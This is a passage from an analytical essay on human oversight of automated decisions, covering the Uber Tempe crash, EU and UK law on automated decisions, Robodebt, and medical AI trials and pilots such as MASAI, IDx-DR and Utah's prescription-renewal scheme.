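On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, which made her a human on the loop.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The board used the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the collision.

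| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency but holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the car starts to slow down gradually |
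| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it no longer used her previous positions, so it failed to detect that she was crossing. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect people to do that.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The car gave the operator no alert when the delay began. If the hardest braking the software allowed could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system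 would have avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, assuming the sensors worked perfectly.

Vasquez could control where she looked. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Video showed Vasquez looking down for nearly a third of the journey, and a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone, according to Newsday (2023). She had no control over the car's design. An operator who watched the road but waited for its alert would have had a fifth of a second to react, in which time the car travelled about 12 feet.

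The company controlled much more. Its testing division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, so the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use a tablet. Every car had a camera pointing at the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. In less than a year, their checks had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones, so the company had good reason to expect more violations. The NTSB found no evidence that anybody had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash, though she had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself.

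The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through its poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's lax supervision of testing as contributing factors. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

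Prosecutors did have to consider blame. The local county attorney's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. The case then went back to the first county. Prosecutors there charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

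Accountability was therefore split among several parties. The NTSB explained the crash, and only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported. It also put a second person back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

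Htin regards Vasquez as a "liability sponge" who absorbed the blame for a badly designed system. This is only partly convincing. Watching a television programme is more deliberate than letting one's mind wander, and someone whose entire task was to watch the road can fairly take some blame for not watching it. But the NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and the Straits Times article mentions an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30 percent of people let a partly automated car drive straight into an object. Uber should have expected some of its operators to stop paying attention, and it had removed several safeguards that would have made this less dangerous. With a distracted driver, the test car was in one respect less safe than an ordinary Volvo, which would have had its emergency braking on. Vasquez's best complaint is that she was the only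 person prosecuted, since the people who made those decisions had more control over the danger than she did.

### Meaningful human control

If having a person in the driver's seat isn't enough, we need a way to tell when human control is real. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under *tracking*, the system has to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Under *tracing*, its results have to lead back to at least one person who helped design or use it, understands what it can do, and accepts moral responsibility for it.

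The test car clearly failed the tracking condition, because a person in the road is one of the strongest reasons to brake. Whether it met the tracing condition is less clear. Some engineers understood the one-second delay, and Vasquez's training had covered the system's limits, but it was nobody's specific job to assess the combined danger of the delay, the disabled brakes and the lone operator.

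A pharmacist who has to approve 400 software-recommended renewals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If it takes five minutes to read a full record, she can read at most 96 of the 400.

To test for tracking, the clinic can ask whether the decision would change if a relevant fact changed. Suppose a patient has told a nurse that the tablets make him faint. If the software reads the nurse's notes and refuses the renewal, the process responds to that reason without the pharmacist's help. If the information appears only in the full record, she will miss it in about three-quarters of such cases, unless something on her screen shows her which records to open. The conditions don't set how often a process must respond to count as under control, but most patients would surely expect it to respond more often than that.

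The tracing condition depends on what people know. If nobody has told the pharmacist which records the software leaves out or how often it is wrong, a bad renewal does not trace back to her in the required sense, even if her name is on it. It might trace back to the medical director who set the target of 400, if he knew how the software fails and how little time she had. If he never asked, it may not trace back to anyone. The clinic would have no meaningful human control, even though it had a human in the loop for every decision. A fully automated service could meet both conditions if its software responded to the right facts and a director who understood its failures took responsibility for running it.

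The pharmacist's control may also weaken with time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and were then worse at noticing when those systems made mistakes, even obvious ones. He therefore recommends testing whether reviewers can still detect failures after using a system for a long time.

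Htin argues that because human attention is limited, a regulator that requires people to do something they cannot do reliably is in effect requiring them to breach their legal duty. A clinic that wanted the pharmacist to be accountable would have to give her fewer cases, better information, or both.

### How often professionals answer for their mistakes

The argument for an accountable human assumes that professionals answer for their errors. In medicine, the best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study. Nurses and medical-records analysts screened about 30,000 hospital records from 1984 in New York State, and doctors reviewed the roughly one in four that were flagged, looking for injuries caused by negligent care. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) then matched the records to malpractice claims. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, only eight had filed a claim.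 After adjusting for how the sample was drawn, the share who filed was about 1.5 percent.

For most of the claims in the sample, the reviewers had found no negligent injury in the patient's records. When Brennan, Sox and Burstin (1996) followed up 46 closed claims, they found that the severity of a patient's disability predicted payment, but negligence did not. Patients received money in five of the nine cases where the reviewers had found a negligent injury and in ten of the 24 where they had found no injury from treatment. These numbers are small, and it is difficult to judge from old records whether care was negligent, so reviewers' mistakes could explain some of the mismatch.

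Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000) later found that 97 percent of patients injured by negligence in Utah and Colorado did not sue. But claims may reach the right result more often than the New York follow-up suggested. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) reviewed 1,452 closed claims from several American insurers and found that about 73 percent of the injuries due to error led to a payment, while about 72 percent of the claims without an error led to none. The main failure therefore seems to be that most injured patients never make a claim. Schaffer, Jena and colleagues (2017) also found that the rate of paid claims per American doctor fell by 56 percent between 1992–1996 and 2009–2014.

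Doctors answer for mistakes outside the courts too. They may have to explain themselves to colleagues, a licensing board or a grieving family, and many feel terrible about errors that no patient ever discovers. The figures also come from the United States, where suing is expensive and patients may have to rely on a lawyer who will take the case for a share of the award. Even so, a patient harmed by a doctor's negligence has only a small chance of getting compensation through the courts. A company that automatically reported its software's errors and paid the victims would answer for its mistakes far more reliably than doctors do through the courts, but companies have little incentive to do this unless the law requires it.

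### Records, tests and secrecy

Automation can make it easier to explain a mistake. After the crash in Tempe, Vasquez told the police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The car's records showed that an operator would have had a clear view of her for 5.6 seconds, and that the software had failed to identify her consistently. Uber could then run its revised software on the same events, but nobody can put a doctor back in the same consultation to see whether new training would have changed her decision.

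In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that discrimination can be easier to detect in software than in people, who may hide their motives or not know them. Suppose a clinic suspects that its software refuses painkillers to women more readily than to men. It can run 10,000 real records through the software twice, changing only the patient's sex, and count how many decisions change. This would be hard to do with a doctor, who would soon notice that the records were repeated. The test can miss some bias because other details in a record may reveal the patient's sex. The clinic should therefore also compare how the software treats men and women with similar medical needs.

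Kleinberg and colleagues say this depends on the law requiring companies to keep the data they used to train the software, along with a record of what they trained it to predict, and to let others examine both. If a supplier claims all of this is a trade secret, the software's decision may be harder to examine than a doctor's, because a court can at least order the doctor to give evidence. Logs can also be useless if they leave out which version of the software made the decision. Htin adds that non-disclosure agreements can hide failures, and that the developer may never see the records of a failure if only the company using the software holds them.

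One remedy is to make secrecy costly for developers. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 2026, helps victims who would find it excessively difficult to prove how a complex AI system harmed them. If a victim shows that the system likely caused the harm, the court must presume that it did unless the developer produces evidence to rebut this. A developer may be able to do so if it kept good logs, but will probably have to pay damages if it kept none.

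## The right to a human decision and the laws that require one

Liability rules help people harmed by a machine's mistakes. But some people object to being judged by a machine at all, even when it decides correctly. Several governments have given people a legal right to some human involvement. Whether people should have this right depends on how a correct decision could still wrong someone.

### Whether a correct machine decision can wrong someone

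The argument from dignity is that a person deserves to have another person think about her case when something serious is at stake. If software alone decided that a mother should lose custody of her child, nobody would have considered her, even if the decision was right. The kind of decision matters, since few people mind a scanner marking their multiple-choice exam. Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, also doubts that officials are reliably more respectful than machines. A woman applying for welfare might well prefer a form on a screen to having to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may simply dislike her.

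A second argument is that automated decisions treat people as members of a group. A credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan from how people with similar characteristics have behaved, so a woman who has never missed a payment can get a poor score because of what others did. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on what is easy to count, and that this changes the nature of the decision. But people generalise too. A bank manager who judges applicants by their accent and postcode also treats them as members of a group, though probably less openly.

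Huq uses an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to find what might be special about individual evidence. A laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. One person assumes that it is blue now, and another looks and sees that it is. Both have good grounds for their belief, but only the second person's belief would have been different if the screen had been red. This difference matters for punishment because, if courts convicted people based on statistics about their neighbourhood, staying honest would not protect anyone from conviction, and the law would deter less crime. However, Huq points out that governments mostly use machine learning to predict what people will do, and the argument is weaker for predictions.

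The argument from mercy is that no rule anticipates every case, so somebody should be free to make exceptions. Huq replies that nobody has a right to mercy, and that discretion can do harm. After the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory instead of binding in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Even so, it seems sensible to give somebody the power to make exceptions, since that person could handle the unusual cases without deciding all the ordinary ones.

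The strongest argument for a right to a human decision is that people need to be able to contest decisions. Huq describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Nobody found the mistake until a conscientious official looked into it. This argument concerns wrong decisions, but appeals can produce them too. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which wealthy parents appeal against low grades their children deserved, and some succeed.

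Suppose a housing office's software refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. Forty of those 50 appeal, and a reviewer grants 30 of their appeals. Another 300 applicants who were rightly refused also appeal, and the reviewer wrongly grants 45 of those appeals. That leaves 20 wrong refusals and 45 wrong grants, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 65. If she had wrongly granted only 15, it would have fallen to 35. But if a wrong refusal does twice as much harm as a wrong grant, the review reduces total harm even with 45 wrong grants, from 100 units to 85, counting each wrong grant as one unit.

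### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq concludes that none of these arguments supports a general right to a human decision. He would keep machines away from moral judgements, and from cases where there is no good measure of what they are meant to predict. Elsewhere he proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the machine must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry performance standards. Courts would also expect it to respect privacy, equality and fair procedure. If an appeal revealed that the software lacked a relevant fact, he would rather improve the software for everyone than correct one case at a time.

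Huq's proposal is attractive when a fault affects thousands of people, but it would not help Catherine Taylor find housing quickly. One person would also struggle to enforce it, because a refused applicant knows only about her own case and would need data on thousands of decisions to show that the software was badly calibrated. The industry's common standard might also be low, and Huq accepts that the details need more work.

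Two examples show what each right leaves out. In one clinic, software refuses to renew Emma's painkillers. The refusal is correct because she is becoming dependent on them, but nobody can say what in her record led to it. In another clinic, a doctor refuses to renew Frank's painkillers. She listens to him for 20 minutes and kindly explains that his record shows an overdose, but the person who overdosed was a different patient with the same name.

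Under a right to a human decision, Emma has a complaint but Frank, who is needlessly in pain, does not. Under a right to a well-calibrated decision, neither has a complaint if the software and the doctor are both accurate overall, because this right concerns the quality of the process and allows for some mistakes. The doctor helped Frank by telling him about the overdose, since he can now say that it wasn't his. An on-screen message giving the same reason would have helped him just as much, provided somebody could correct the record.

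People refused by an automated system should get a reason, because without one they can't tell whether the refusal is correct. The best case for human involvement is that someone has to hear objections the software's designers did not expect, and have the power to act on them. This is a reason to involve a person after the decision, but not necessarily before it.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

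The most important law of this kind is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, explained how it works in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. Article 22 applies if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is there a decision about a person?
2. Does it rest solely on automated processing?
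3. Does it have legal effects for that person, or affect him or her to a similar degree?

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The CJEU treats the rule as a ban in principle, so people do not have to invoke it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In these cases the machine can decide first, and the person has a right to have someone review the decision afterwards.

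The rule is stricter for sensitive data, including health data. A clinic that wanted its software to refuse prescriptions by itself would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that allowed this for reasons of substantial public interest.

The SCHUFA case was about what counts as a "decision". SCHUFA is a German company that calculates people's credit scores and sells them to lenders. A woman whom the court called OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

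If the CJEU had accepted that SCHUFA made no decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU instead ruled that the score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low.

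This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by having an employee pass on a machine's answer. A bank clerk who sees a low score and clicks "refuse" is in much the same position as the doctor who approved a renewal because of one line on her screen. But the CJEU did not say how strongly a lender has to rely on a score. If banks still lent to a third of applicants with low scores, it would be much less clear that the score was the decision.

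In February 2025, the same court ruled on a second credit case, in which an Austrian woman had been refused a mobile phone contract worth about €10 a month. It held that a company must explain, in a way the person can understand, which of their data it used and how. Sending a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to see the information and decide how much to disclose. If software alone had refused Emma painkillers, she would therefore have a good claim to an explanation under EU law, even though the refusal was correct.

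### Two reviewers, and a delay

Article 22 of the GDPR protects the person affected by a decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act governs how companies build high-risk systems, such as those used in credit scoring, policing and medicine. People must be able to oversee these systems effectively, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system.

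Experiments on radiologists suggest that staying aware of automation bias may not do much to reduce it. Regulators will also have to decide what counts as proof that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. Finding out whether a pharmacist overrides the system on the right prescriptions takes an experiment, because a checklist can confirm only that she has an override button.

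Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes picking people out of a crowd by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20 percent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4 percent of them. But if both reviewers are fooled by the same likenesses, the figure could be close to 20 percent. Requiring two confirmations also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of true matches, and their mistakes are independent, 19 percent will be rejected.

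The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law, although these are some of the areas where a false match could do the most harm.

The high-risk rules do not bind companies yet. They were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and the national bodies that will check compliance. The National Law Review reports that rules for stand-alone systems, such as those used in credit assessment and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, and lists human oversight among the delayed duties.

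### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Significant decisions made solely by machine, which the old rule banned unless an exception applied, are now generally allowed, provided the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A tighter rule still applies to decisions based on health data and other sensitive information. A British bank can therefore let software refuse loans without showing that this is necessary for a contract, but a clinic has much less freedom to let software refuse painkillers.

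The Act also says that a decision is solely automated if it was made without "meaningful human involvement". That should stop a company from escaping the safeguards by having somebody click "approve" without reviewing the decision. The Act doesn't specify how much involvement is meaningful, though ministers can make regulations on this.

| Rule | Main requirement | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
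| EU GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision solely by machine, with three exceptions | Applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, stand-alone systems | Effective human oversight of high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, AI in regulated products | Effective human oversight of high-risk systems | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| UK rules under the 2025 Act | Significant machine decisions allowed with safeguards, and restricted for sensitive data | Apply since February 2026 |

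Somebody refused a loan by an automated decision may find little practical difference between Britain and the EU, because in both she can ask for a person to look at the decision. The difference is larger for lenders, which in the EU must justify automating such decisions before they do so. The United States has no general federal law of this kind, although some states restrict how insurers use AI.

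### Green's case against human oversight

All these laws rest on the assumption that the person they require will do some good. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined that assumption in 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 does. Another 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

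His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies require of them. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is easy to evade because, read literally, it doesn't apply if a human has even a token role. A right to ask for a human afterwards puts the burden on the person already harmed, who may not know the right exists. Human discretion also often makes decisions worse. American judges frequently overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, which increases the number of people in jail. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. None of the seven documents precisely defines "meaningful" review.

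The evidence on human review generally supports Green, but not in every case. He cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their software's errors. People also improve on a machine's decisions when they are better at the task than it is, as in the bird-identification experiment.

Green's second objection is that these policies make bad software look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate program by pointing out that an official has the final say, and can then blame the official when something goes wrong. In this way, the law helps to create the moral crumple zone described earlier.

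He proposes "institutional oversight" rather than full automation. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any proposed human review works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. He thinks governments should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with a human in the loop.

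Public approval has its own risks. Huq mentions that in 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over were far less successful. But asking for evidence before an agency starts is hard to object to, and it would apply to the human reviewer as well as the software.

### The jobs a human is given

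Lawmakers who require a human decision seldom say what the human is for. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists nine roles. A person may be there to correct errors, take over in a breakdown, give reasons, protect the dignity of those affected, or carry the liability. They may also be there to show that human values have a place in the process, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help people deal with the system.

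A pharmacist whose job is to correct errors needs time and full records, while one whose job is to explain refusals needs to be good with patients and to know the real reasons. If the law requires only "a human", a clinic can hire one pharmacist, give her 72 seconds per case and claim that she does both jobs. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which job the human must do and to regulate the whole system of people and software. On this view, Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about correcting errors, while Article 22 of the GDPR is more about giving people a hearing.

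The distinction is also a reply to Green. A reviewer who is poor at finding errors on her own may still be useful for hearing appeals. She doesn't have to spot Frank's false overdose among thousands of records, because Frank will tell her about it. Even a slow and rather weak appeal gives him a chance he would not have if the software's decision were final.

A right to appeal may help few people. If 100 people are wrongly refused, 10 of them appeal and half of those appeals succeed, 95 still have the wrong decision.

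### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government removes human checks. Its welfare agency had long compared the income people reported with their tax records. When the two didn't match, staff investigated selected cases and could ask employers for payslips. From 2015, the government moved this work to an automated system, which by late 2016 was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as staff had previously handled in a year. People now had to prove that they did not owe money, sometimes with payslips several years old.

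If they couldn't, or didn't reply, the system usually divided their annual income equally between the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the system assigns her A$500 of income for every fortnight she claimed. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it demands A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 that she doesn't owe.

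Robodebt used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning, and the software worked as its designers intended, but the rule it applied was wrong. The federal judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in July 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

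The commission found that officials had warned of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. In early 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, in a briefing that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to the cabinet soon afterwards said that no change was needed and did not mention averaging. The commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and it rejected the explanation that this had been an oversight.

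Some of the scheme's victims could appeal to an independent tribunal, whose members repeatedly ruled from 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government accepted these rulings in individual cases without appealing, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people never heard about them. In 2018 an outside law firm produced draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department left it as a draft. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

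Restoring the old staff checks would have prevented many of the false debts, because staff who rang an employer would have learned when the student had worked. But it would not have made averaging lawful, and staff had sometimes used averages before 2015. The written justification Green recommends might not have been enough either, because the written proposal the cabinet received was misleading. Publishing the 2014 legal advice and the tribunal's rulings would probably have done more, since any welfare recipient with a false debt could then have quoted the rulings.

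## Medicine: screening, prescribing and diagnosis

Medical researchers can assign patients at random to different arrangements and count the mistakes in each. They therefore test an automated system against the staff it replaces much more often than welfare agencies, which rarely do so.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, and two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial compared this with using software to give every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

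*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one arrangement or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. The trial's main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These missed cancers matter most because they tend to be aggressive.

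| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12 percent drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 35 percent drop to an 18 percent rise. But the trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20 percent, and it did. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, or from two readings per woman to about 1.1.

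The extra detection is harder to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with the software, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared later. The next round of screening would presumably have caught many of the others. Some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause trouble, in which case treatment harmed the women who had them. The results so far do not include data on deaths.

MASAI is good evidence for dividing the work between radiologists and software, but not for full automation, because at least one radiologist looked at every scan. To test full automation, researchers would have to let the software clear low-risk scans that nobody else saw. No group relied on the software alone, so the trial cannot show whether the radiologists improved on it. It does show that a screening programme can use software without getting worse overall, even though wrong suggestions misled radiologists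 in laboratory studies of automation bias.

Both arrangements misclassified about 16 or 17 of every 1,000 women, counting misses and false alarms together. That is roughly 98.4 percent reliability per woman, well short of 99.9 percent. A clinic that recalled nobody would have been right about 99.2 percent of these women but would have found no cancers.

### Devices that already decide alone

Some medical devices already work without a clinician. The best known is IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy. In this disease, diabetes damages the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and a patient can lose sight before noticing anything wrong. An assistant at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist,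 or that she should be retested in a year. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor, and it does not look for any other eye disease.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the device at ten primary care sites. Of the 819 patients with a full set of results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy according to specialists who read more detailed images. The software detected 173 of these cases and missed 25. It also raised 65 false alarms among the other 621 patients, so its result was correct for about 89 percent of the 819 patients.

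The consequences of errors and the low uptake of testing help explain why a regulator let a machine decide alone at 89 percent. A false alarm leads only to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have regularly anyway. A miss is more serious, but the disease usually develops slowly and the patient is due back in a year. Many patients would otherwise not be tested at all. In ACCESS, a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes (Wolf and colleagues, 2024), everyone offered the automated test on the spot completed it, while only 22 percent of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. At those rates, an automated test that catches 87 percent of cases would find 87 of every 100 patients with the disease, while a perfect test that required a referral would find 22.

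The developer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for wrong results when clinics use the device as intended, and carries malpractice insurance to cover it. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability and carry insurance in this way. Digital Diagnostics can afford to do so because the device's task is narrow, which lets the company estimate how many cases the device will miss. The clinic still has to make the referral, and would be responsible if it forgot.

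Reading chest X-rays is a broader task, and ChestLink, which gained European approval in 2022, automates only part of it. It issues a report by itself only when it is highly confident that an X-ray is normal, and leaves the rest to radiologists. This caution limits how many X-rays it can report. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested it on X-rays from 1,529 Danish hospital patients. It flagged 99.1 percent of the abnormal ones, but could have correctly reported only about 8 percent of all the X-rays by itself. Ten of the roughly 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal in some way.

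An implanted defibrillator has only seconds to determine whether a racing heart needs a shock, so there may be no time to consult a doctor. Unnecessary treatment is painful and possibly dangerous. Moss, Schuger and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 1,500 patients to different device settings. Setting the device to act only at a higher heart rate cut the risk of a first unnecessary treatment by 79 percent and the risk of death by 55 percent, compared with the usual settings. Doctors improved the device's decisions by choosing a better threshold in advance, without reviewing any decision as it was made.

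### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic's renewal service in Utah handles a much wider range of decisions than an eye test. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software checks a national pharmacy database, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health. If the software finds no problem, it proposes a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, for which Doctronic charges $4. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The original list of about 190 drugs included vitamin D, blood thinners and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms, so the harm from one bad renewal varies greatly by drug.

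When it applied, Doctronic told the state that its AI's treatment plan had matched a doctor's in 99.2 percent of 500 cases. The four disagreements could plausibly have come from a true disagreement rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 2 percent. The cases were urgent-care consultations, not renewals, and the software's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81 percent of them. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that one of them has called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which no study of 500 cases could establish.

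Software can also agree with doctors and still be wrong. Gitau (2026) makes this point in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* with the example of bone marrow samples, where experienced specialists classify borderline cells differently. A program that agrees with 94 percent of their labels has matched a professional consensus that may be wrong about some patients. In Doctronic's study, the doctor and the software could have made the same mistake.

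Press reports in January 2026 described a plan for doctors to review the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI would act alone in that class. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has different terms. Despite its title, both sides had signed it in October 2025.

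| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5 to 10 percent |

Phase one has a human in the loop. From phase two onwards, each renewal the AI approves is fully automated, because the pharmacy may dispense the tablets before a doctor reviews the decision.

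By the rule of three, finding no errors in 1,250 patients would rule out only error rates above about 0.24 percent, so the review plan was too small to show 99.9 percent reliability. It could show even less about individual drug classes. The agreement lists at least nine, so 250 patients spread evenly would give about 28 in each. If doctors found no errors in 28 patients on blood thinners, the true error rate for that class could still be as high as 10 percent.

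### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The AI proposed a renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the proposed renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second doctor reviewed the rest, and that at least one of the two doctors approved in 97 percent of cases.

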